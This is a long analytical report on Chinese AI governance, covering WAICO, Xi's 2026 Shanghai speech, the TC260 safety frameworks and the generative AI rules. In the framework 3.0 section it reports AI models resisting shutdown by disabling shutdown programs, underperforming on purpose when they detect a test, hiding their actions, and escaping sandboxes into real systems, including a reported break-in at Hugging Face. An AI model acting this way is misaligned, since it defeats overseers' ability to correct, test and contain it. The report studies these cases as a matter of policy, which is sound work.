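In July 2025 China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the plan's thirteen points covers safety governance, and most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data, energy, standards and cooperation. Yao and colleagues, at Fudan University, write that over the following year China moved from principles to institutions and projects. Some of these were small, such as a capacity-building course in Shanghai that October with 38 participants from 21 countries. By April 2026 seven countries had installed Mazu, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. Yao and colleagues concede that the value of some projects is still unproven.

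At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No major Western democracy was among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed by the end of July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total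 to 37.

A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, ban a model or penalise a member.

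The foreign ministry announced the signing without giving a budget or explaining how members would share the costs. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior official at the ministry, said in 2025 that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. After the signing, Graylin was still waiting for WAICO's first substantive work programme.

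WAICO doesn't fit easily with China's 2023 proposal to discuss an AI body within the UN. The new organisation is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, does not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

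One attraction of going outside the UN is speed. China took WAICO from proposal to signature in less than a year. UN members agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the Dialogue first met almost two years later. The comparison unfairly favors WAICO, since signing an agreement is easier than running an institution. China also chose its partners and asked little of them. An agreement that restrained the leading AI companies would need the United States to join, and would probably take much longer.

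### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, Xinhua's English version of the speech, put four questions to the world:

- How can people get along with thinking machines?
- How can they ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can they meet the ethical challenges of technology "through adaptive governance"?
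- How can everyone benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening?

The official English translation weakens the claim about lagging rules. It omits the Chinese text's reference to governance keeping up and presents adaptive governance as the answer. Xi did not define adaptive governance, but scholars generally use the term for rules that governments revise as they learn more. Chinese officials call a similar approach agile governance.

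Xi's main proposals for managing AI risk were laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had given the Politburo much the same list in April 2025, and the CAC's safety framework of September 2026 reuses his wording. These measures could work within China because the state can order companies to report incidents and shut a service down. Nobody has that authority worldwide, so an international warning system would depend on governments and companies telling their rivals about failures. Xi didn't propose any body to collect such reports.

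Xi also wanted AI to be "always under human control". This could mean that a person approves each important action, that someone supervises and can step in, or only that an off switch exists. An AI agent that carries out thousands of steps an hour might have an off switch but no person approving each important action. Because Xi did not say which he meant, it is easy to endorse the demand but hard to test whether an AI system meets it.

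In the same passage he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. The complaint is mainly about American export controls and trade blacklists, which Graylin's Chinese contacts named as their main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Some of those contacts argued that a shortage of chips also harms safety, because laboratories with little computing power cut back on testing. This is plausible, although a laboratory with more chips could also use them to build stronger models.

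China's own conduct undermines the complaint. Two months later Chen Yixin treated online rumours, closed-source software and ordinary workers' use of foreign chatbots as matters of national security. Graylin and colleagues also cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its advanced models. Xi did not say how to tell a legitimate security restriction from an excessive one, so each government can apply his principle to the other.

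He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", and gave no hint of wanting to slow it down. His most concrete promises concerned development. Over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and bring the Mazu weather system to 30 countries. If China keeps the first promise, it will train about a thousand people a year, compared with 38 on the 2025 course.

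The conference's closing document was more specific about the newest systems. In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the organisers asked leading AI companies to develop their technology prudently and deploy frontier models safely. They also called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, ways to trace what agents have done, and global mechanisms for managing crises caused by terrorists or criminals misusing AI. These proposals address governance lag better than most of the 2023 initiative because they name the products that are developing faster than the rules. But a chair's statement is not an agreement between states, and companies have no duty to follow it.

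### Influence, censorship and verification

Critics argue that China's programme is mainly a way to win influence and customers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the programme's supporters. Yao and colleagues list Tencent's planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia, TikTok's new servers in Thailand and Chinese driverless trucks at the British port of Felixstowe among the "international public goods" that China provides. These are ordinary business, though the products may be useful. Shared standards could help the same companies, since a government that adopts a standard that Chinese products already meet can buy those products more easily.

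The case looks different for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A Ugandan team used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to build Sunflower, which covers 31 of the country's languages. Uganda can keep using Sunflower even if it falls out with China, whereas a customer of a closed foreign service could suddenly lose access. But the team would still need Chinese companies to keep publishing newer models.

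Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, worries that China's censorship norms will spread along with its technology. For its *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the group tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model avoided questions about Xi, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, but answered directly when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. This is good evidence that a Chinese model can carry political restrictions to users abroad. The report also describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 percent of those involving more permissive ones, so the problem is not confined to Chinese products.

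There is less evidence that WAICO itself will spread censorship. It has not published a content standard, and under the sovereignty clause of 2023, foreign suppliers should follow local law, which would protect speech in a liberal country. The clause is more likely to help governments that already censor, by giving them an international principle to cite when they ask a foreign company to censor its chatbot.

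Verification is the more serious weakness. China asks for AI that people can audit, trace and control, but its proposals don't make anyone responsible for checking this. A researcher at the Shanghai conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely missing from the priorities of Chinese laboratories. Without outside checks, foreign governments cannot tell which account is more accurate.

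Several Chinese participants told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also reports a proposal for shared tests and a common way of classifying incidents. It drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed agreed procedures even though they did not trust each other. This would be a modest start, but it would do more to close the gap in world governance than another declaration of principles.

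The strongest argument for China's programme is representation. Rich countries lead most international work on AI rules, and following several sets of talks at once is expensive for a small foreign ministry. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China presents itself as speaking for countries "who are being left behind in the AI race". WAICO gives its members a forum that the G7 does not, but it gives them no say over what OpenAI or DeepSeek releases. Their influence within WAICO will depend on how its Council votes and who pays for its work.

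### How other governments have responded

Leaders who went to Shanghai mostly spoke about what they hoped to gain. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking, according to Caixin Global. These requests and offers had more to do with China's offers of training and technology than with its warnings about human control.

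The United States opposes "centralized global AI governance" as a threat to innovation and national sovereignty, while European countries generally favour stronger international rules, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025). At the UN dialogue in July 2026, TNW reports, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and Chinese officials promoted their country's cheap open-source models as a public good. Neither side offered to put its most capable models under international supervision.

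Graylin advises Western governments to take part in WAICO's technical work or become observers, because a boycott would leave China to shape AI capacity building in the developing world. He thinks China intends WAICO to rival the UN process, but that its work could complement a global AI fund Guterres has proposed. His advice is sensible if the working groups turn out to be open and technical, but observers will have little to contribute if the groups mostly promote Chinese products.

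Singapore has dealt with China more selectively. The foreign ministry's announcements do not name Singapore among WAICO's signatories, although they don't list all 29 founders. But Singapore's national AI programme has built a language model for South-East Asia on Alibaba's Qwen, replacing an earlier version based on Meta's Llama. Yao and colleagues say the programme switched because Qwen better fits the region's languages and cultures, and note that the new model can run on consumer devices. Singapore also belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose ministers have agreed with China to start a joint AI safety network covering model risks, deepfakes and emergencies.

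## The safety governance frameworks and the loss of human control

Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but his speeches don't explain how people might lose it. The nearest thing to an official explanation is in the safety governance frameworks from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, which has published a new version every September since 2024. Much of each framework covers familiar problems such as biased data and hacked software. The passages on loss of control are short, and TC260 has rewritten them each time.

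### From a possibility to a trend

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The clause describes future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that, according to the framework, this "could not be ruled out". TC260's own English version states without that hedge that "there is a risk", so it gave foreign readers a firmer warning.

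Version 2.0, of September 2025, added a possible cause of loss of control, a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence that is larger than anyone expected. The AI might then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. Regulators who expect gradual progress can hope to see a danger coming, but a leap might leave them no time to write a rule. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained the principle as a guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

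Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer considered unsatisfying.

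According to the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), AI is already showing a "self-accelerating trend" (*zi jiasu taishi*), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a better AI, which then does more of the work of building its own successor. TC260 writes that people should watch closely whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what they can predict and control.

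| Version | Date | Key words | What TC260 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | "could not be ruled out" | Future AI might compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | a sudden "leap" | A jump in intelligence might come before that struggle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | a "self-accelerating trend" | AI already shows signs of improving itself; whether people will keep control is an open question |

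The claims about the present have become stronger over the three versions, but the 2026 preface is more cautious about the outcome and does not describe machines that want power. It also gives no measurements of self-acceleration, a term that could cover two situations. In the first, which is common, engineers use AI to write code and design chips but still decide what to build. Only the second, in which AI runs the whole cycle and human work no longer limits the pace, would make it very hard for people to intervene.

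Some Chinese developers would like to get closer to AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The trend that TC260 wants people to watch is therefore also a goal of companies that the state encourages.

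### Unintended behaviour

In version 3.0, TC260 now lists several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour among the ordinary technical defects of models, along with false answers and weak safeguards. This change is less dramatic than others in the version but may matter more. According to TC260, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, or get around security protections to complete a task. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions.

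A box in the text gives examples. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown program. Others recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. Another model, trying to raise its test score, exploited flaws in its isolated environment and broke into a real outside system. TC260 attributes all this to "industry reports" and names no report, company or model.

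The last example matches the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an internal OpenAI model. If that is the source, an official Chinese document included a new kind of accident about two months after it was in the news. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The box gives no names, so readers cannot tell whether TC260 also had Chinese models in mind.

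Zheng Youde, a commentator writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cautions against reading too much into such cases. He accepts as fact that a model broke out of a test, but argues that judgements about whether this would happen in ordinary use, and how much damage it would do, still need evidence. He adds that the escape alone cannot justify stopping research. These distinctions are useful, but the Hugging Face case weakens the usual reassurance that behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, because the agents obtained credentials and read private data on another company's working systems.

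In its section on cyberattacks, TC260's new account of loss of control describes an agent with a legitimate task that crosses a boundary and attacks a system because the attack helps it finish. The account does not depend on AI becoming conscious or wanting to rule. Version 1.0 relied partly on self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test for. The new account gives regulators something to check, because engineers can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command.

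### How Framework 3.0 works

TC260 sorts AI risks by source. Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, and when agents and robots act in the world. Secondary risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether. Loss of control therefore falls under all three categories. A model that deceives its testers has an inherent flaw, an agent that launches its own cyberattack is an application risk, and an AI that nobody can stop is a secondary risk.

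TC260 then sets out technical countermeasures for each kind of risk, and broader governance measures such as better rules, testing and management. It also gives guidelines for the research, deployment, operation and use of AI. An appendix applies the approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks.

The guidelines divide the work among those who develop, deploy and use a system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples from version 2.0, whose basic structure TC260 has kept. When a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, for example, the developer should be able to restore an earlier version of the model if an update goes wrong. The company should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before connecting them and keep logs once the agent is running. Its staff should avoid entering sensitive data. Version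 2.0 also includes a kill switch, which would help only if someone noticed faulty payments in time and the agent did not interfere with the switch.

These duties fall mostly on companies, so much depends on who checks their work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, said in CNR's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026) that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that compliance testing still had gaps. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of a model's safeguards. Those safeguards are central to preventing loss of control, so the framework relies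 partly on tests that the CAC's own experts consider incomplete.

### Grading a risk

TC260 introduced grading in version 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grading principles in Appendix 1 of version 3.0 rest on three factors: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. In July 2026, TC260 released a draft national standard that sets out a grading procedure. According to China Briefing, a business advisory publication, assessors would look at the setting, the task and the system's capabilities, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and then choose one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. If one system's risks fell into different levels, the strictest would apply.

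Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters in one ward.

1. The setting is medicine, where mistakes can injure people, so the assessor starts cautiously.
2. The system has little autonomy, because a doctor reads every letter before it goes out.
3. The scale is small, and a fault would affect a few dozen patients.
4. The assessor might reasonably call the risk "general".

Now the developer lets the same model adjust insulin doses by itself in 300 hospitals. The setting has not changed, but no doctor approves each dose, and one bad update could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. The assessor might rate a leak of patient records "relatively serious" and wrong doses "major". The whole system would then be rated "major", however well it protects privacy. The hospitals could lower the grade by having a nurse confirm each change, which is the kind of incentive grading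 should create.

Grading AI by setting and scale works well for products but poorly for the most capable models before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal model being tested. It had no customers and no ordinary setting, so its grade could have been low just when it was most dangerous. A regulator would need a separate grade for what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

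Likelihood is also hard to estimate for an event that has never happened. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank acknowledged that highly capable AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Another assessor could accept the same evidence, give more weight to severity and rank loss of control as a top priority. The grading method cannot settle that disagreement, because there are no past cases to show which estimate is right.

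### Running alongside the technology

TC260 addresses governance lag directly in Principle 1.2. It calls for regulators to guide AI actively, detect changes, respond quickly and target their measures precisely, through a mechanism that "travels with and runs beside" the technology (*suixing banpao*). CNR quotes Li as saying that this keeps the framework and the technology developing in step.

It is fair to say that the framework documents themselves have kept pace with AI. Around the end of 2025, AI products began to move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and by the following September TC260 had written a separate risk section and an appendix for agents. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the yearly revisions as small, quick steps in *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), an interview with the state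 broadcaster CCTV. Few legislatures could match that speed. But TC260 can revise the framework every year because it is voluntary, so ministries don't need to bargain over their powers and companies have less reason to resist.

The principle also assumes that regulators can keep up by responding quickly. If AI speeds up its own development, the time between a warning and the harm will shrink, and yearly revisions will help less and less. TC260's worry about self-acceleration is therefore a reason to doubt its method, at least for the most capable models.

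A second tool for learning quickly is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial where a company tests a new product within agreed limits. It differs from a technical sandbox, the isolated computer environment where engineers test a model. TC260 wants regulatory sandboxes to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and to give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them.

For the insulin system, this would be a sensible way round Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators could allow it in two hospitals, have nurses check every dose and expand the trial only if the results were good. They would learn about the harms while the product was still easy to change. Room for mistakes is valuable only while people can still reverse them, and a trial of a powerful agent is riskier because it depends on the technical sandbox holding. A text box in the framework describes a model that got out.

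### Innovation, catastrophe and export controls

A sentence at the start of the principles sets out most of the framework's political priorities. It describes promoting AI innovation as the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*) and preventing risk as the starting point and goal, and it calls for active research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

The priority for innovation was already in version 1.0, which included the instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". Innovation and safety are sometimes compatible, since a company that finds a flaw before launch protects both its users and its product. But they can conflict, for example when a developer wants a model to train its successor with little human involvement. The priority for innovation is a reason to go ahead, and the preface's warning is a reason not to. None of the five principles specifies which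 should take precedence. The wording on catastrophe is also weak, because TC260 asks people only to research norms for it, not to adopt or obey any.

In *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026), Wen argues that safety measures should be matched to the level of the specific risks people identify as they innovate, and that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation. This is reasonable for harms that grow gradually. But a sudden leap of the kind TC260 described in 2025 would require developers to take precautions before they had identified the risk, and Wen's rule gives them little reason to do so.

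TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. It complains that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to block supply chains, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. This sounds less strange in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both safety and security. Losing an AI service can also endanger safety whatever the cause, for example if a hospital's service suddenly stops.

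The complaint about American trade controls is oddly listed among the inherent risks of AI, beside faulty chips and insecure software, although a foreign government's trade policy is not a defect in the technology. This presents a diplomatic grievance as a technical finding and lets Chinese officials describe the controls as a source of danger. The passage omits that the controls might also slow the development of the most capable systems and so give regulators more time.

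China also uses export controls. Version 1.0 of the framework already called for Chinese suppliers to follow export control rules when they provide models and algorithms abroad. By the end of October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was explaining what "China's new AI export controls" meant for open-weight models.

### From framework to standards

The frameworks are voluntary and carry no penalties. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it called it a "technical document" of the standards committee, in Geopolitechs' translation. Companies may still find it risky to ignore, as with recommended standards. Wen told CCTV that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick for supervising companies, and that companies that follow it should also win users' trust.

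Parts of the earlier versions have moved into standards and guides. In early 2025, a few months after version 1.0, plans for technical standards included risks from frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. A standard on responding to AI emergencies followed later that year. TC260 issued a practice guide on the security of AI applications in January 2026 and a companion guide on ethics in May, before the draft on grading in July. China Briefing notes that the draft's risk categories mirror those of version 2.0.

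The pace of regulation is clearest in the work on grading. TC260 published the principles in September 2025 and the draft standard ten months later. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, which would make the consultation alone last fourteen months. The year may be an error, since 13 September 2026 would be exactly sixty days after publication. Even the final version would be only a recommended standard.

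It is much harder to show that a framework has produced a binding rule. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI soon after version 2.0 appeared, but legislators had probably begun work on it well before. The guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 mention "operational loss of control", but guidelines rank below departmental rules. Geopolitechs suggested in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after regulating generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. On that view, the frameworks are partly a substitute for binding rules. They may also help bring about such rules, since a ministry can more easily require a test that companies already know how to run.

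### The Chinese scientists behind the warning

In May 2024, four months before version 1.0, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Its authors included the Western AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and three scholars with posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Zhang Ya-Qin, a chair professor; and Xue Lan, a specialist in public policy. Tsinghua published the English text with a Chinese translation in *Professor Xue Lan Joins 25 Experts in Publishing a Major Article in Science* (2024).

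The article explains how people could lose control of AI without anyone intending it. Developers train AI with a reward signal, a score for how well the system is doing, but the score rarely captures everything they want. The system may learn to pursue the score instead of its purpose. If it can also act by itself, it might win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. The article warns of an "irreversible loss of human control" and says that governance is lagging behind the technology. It adds that engineers already use AI to automate programming and chip design, which speeds up further progress in AI.

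Version 1.0 of TC260's framework has much the same sequence of resources, copying and power, and version 3.0 includes the point about acceleration. The resemblance suggests influence but does not prove it, because these ideas had circulated among AI safety researchers for years.

Chinese scientists had other ways to be heard. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the Paris summit in early 2025. According to Concordia AI, Xue spoke in July 2026 at a Shanghai forum on frontier AI safety that covered recursive self-improvement, among other subjects. TC260 also invites research institutes and companies to help write its frameworks. In 2025, however, Geopolitechs wrote that much of the academic debate on AI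 governance seemed to have little effect on policy.

Both judgements may be right, because the scientists' vocabulary has been adopted more widely than their remedies. The *Science* article calls for mandatory risk assessments with real consequences. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that the risks are acceptable, and outside auditors would have access from the start of development. The Tsinghua translation softens this last demand by saying only that regulators can require such access, where the English says they "can and should".

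The article also proposes a different answer to governance lag. Governments would write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. Regulators would then not need to write a new rule in the middle of a sudden leap. Choosing the right thresholds and building tests that a model cannot cheat would be hard. Even so, automatic triggers suit the danger TC260 described in 2025 better than an annual revision does.

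### Concern or diplomacy

Version 3.0 seems to have been written partly for foreigners. It comes with a complete English version, promotes WAICO as a platform for cooperation and is presented as an answer to the four questions in Xi's Shanghai speech. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) traces the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China addressed to other governments. Version 3.0 also appeared shortly before talks between China and the United States, and Zheng recommended using it there because the two sides could compare how they classify risks and test models. On this reading, talk of catastrophe has few drawbacks for China and makes it look responsible.

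The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because TC260 has released every version during China's annual cybersecurity week in September, and the date would have been much the same without any talks. The Chinese text also contains much that has no diplomatic use, such as advice on labelling training data and on faulty plug-ins. Officials and drafters explained it to a domestic audience on state television. The clause on loss of control dates from 2024, so it could not have been a response to the American arguments of 2026.

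Concern about losing control also extends beyond TC260. Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) presents the sentence on self-acceleration alongside warnings from Chinese industry leaders, including Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu. However, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as a powerful technology that they can govern. If they expect to stay in control, they can take the danger seriously without thinking it calls for drastic measures, which would explain why they warn of catastrophe and still put innovation first.

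The Chinese government's concern about losing human control of AI seems real, but the frameworks give little indication of how much it would give up to act on that concern. The frameworks can also serve both foreign and domestic purposes, since a government that fears an accident has reason to tell its rivals about the danger.

In mid-November 2026, an article in the party journal *Qiushi* went further than TC260, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, while others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

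## Rules for generative AI services: registration, testing and labels

China's first binding rules on AI dealt with unfair prices, overworked delivery riders, addictive feeds and fake videos, all problems that people had already met on their phones. When chatbots arrived, the CAC regulated them with the tools it had built for those earlier problems, mainly registration, security assessments and labels. Reusing these tools let the CAC act quickly, and it also meant that a regulator of online content wrote the first rules for generative AI.

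### Delivery riders and face swaps

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept cutting the time they allowed for each order, so riders sped and ran red lights to avoid penalties. Shoppers were angry about *shashu* ("killing regulars"), the practice of charging loyal customers more than new ones. Parents complained about feeds their children could not stop using.

The CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2022. The law firm Han Kun's *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026) lists the rule's main duties. Platforms may not use what they know about a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices. They must offer a mode for minors and make their services easier for older people to use. A company whose algorithm could shape public opinion must also assess its security and file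 it with the CAC. At this stage, companies had to file within ten working days after launching a service, so regulators learned about products that were already on the market.

The CAC published a draft just under a year after the *Renwu* article and brought a rule into force about eighteen months after it. The delay would be more than nine years if counted from 2012, when the news app Toutiao began choosing stories for its readers by algorithm. The regulators were responding to public anger about the technology, which arose long after apps had begun using it.

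Fake media caused a separate alarm. In August 2019 an app called Zao let users put their faces on film stars within seconds, and it quickly topped the download charts. Users noticed that its terms gave the company sweeping rights over their photographs, and the industry ministry summoned Zao's owner within days. By January 2020 a rule on online audio and video required labels on such fakes.

The fuller rule on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images or video, took effect on 10 January 2023, more than three years after Zao. A company offering face or voice editing must tell its users to get the consent of the person they imitate, and must label content that could mislead the public. Han Kun notes that the rule covers suppliers of the technology as well as services that use it, so an AI dubbing app and the company that supplies its voice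 model can both have duties.

The CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered text generation, so a Chinese chatbot would have fallen under a dedicated rule once the rule took effect. But its drafters had mostly been thinking about users who deliberately create forgeries, and a chatbot can give a false or forbidden answer that nobody asked for. The rule came on time but was partly aimed at the wrong harm, as Collingridge would have predicted.

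### 258 days

The Interim Measures for generative AI are the best example of how quickly China can regulate a new product.

| Event | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Days after Ernie Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 0 | |
| Baidu opens Ernie Bot to invited users | 16 March 2023 | 106 | 0 |
| CAC publishes its draft | 11 April 2023 | 132 | 26 |
| Comment period closes | 10 May 2023 | 161 | 55 |
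| CAC and six other bodies publish the final text | 13 July 2023 | 225 | 119 |
| Measures take force | 15 August 2023 | 258 | 152 |
| First approved chatbots open to everyone | 31 August 2023 | 274 | 168 |

After ChatGPT's release, the CAC took 132 days to notice it, decide on an approach and write a draft, and another 126 days for consultation, bargaining and notice to companies. The first figure falls to 26 days if counted from the release of Ernie Bot, but that makes the regulators look a little faster than they were.

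Ye (2023) reported in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* that the CAC wanted companies to submit security assessments before they launched services to the public. Baidu's chatbot stayed behind a waiting list until the end of August. So most people in mainland China could not freely use an approved local chatbot until the rule for it was in force. This was true of few other countries, although the waiting list also delayed access for the people on it.

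### What the CAC softened

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates the April draft, which differs in several important ways from the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
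| Training data | Providers guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Scope | Development and use of products that serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; organisations that keep their AI in-house are exempt |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
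| Bad output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Identity of users | Providers must check it | No such clause |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension; no fine |

The draft's accuracy clause set a standard that no company could meet. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment of text, and this process doesn't check the result against the facts. A provider would have been in breach if its chatbot invented a single book title. The final wording instead requires providers to make an effort to be accurate. A company can comply by showing that it tests the model, connects it to reliable sources and fixes errors that users report. A regulator can still act against a company that does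 none of this.

The draft's demand on training data had the same flaw on a larger scale. Developers train models on enormous numbers of web pages, including novels, jokes and arguments. Nobody can guarantee that such material is objective, and it isn't clear what accuracy would mean for a novel. The CAC kept the duties that companies could meet, at least in principle: to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it.

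The change in scope probably mattered more to industry than either. A bank that builds a model for its own analysts, or a university that trains one for research, does not have to file anything as long as the public cannot use the model. The exemption removed a great deal of paperwork for projects that seemed to carry little risk.

Dropping the fine weakened regulators very little. Its maximum was about 15,000 US dollars, too small to matter to a company like Baidu. The CAC can still order a company to suspend its service, which is a more serious threat, and can impose heavier fines under the data and cybersecurity statutes.

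These changes had several causes. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, industry figures and lawyers discussed the draft publicly while the CAC was collecting comments, and many of their objections were technical and reasonable. The economic planning agency and the science ministry, which also had to consider growth, joined the CAC as signatories. One sign of this is that the final text, in Digital Policy Alert's translation of the *Interim Measures*, lists the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which promotes research, among its legal bases, alongside the three security and data laws named in the draft.

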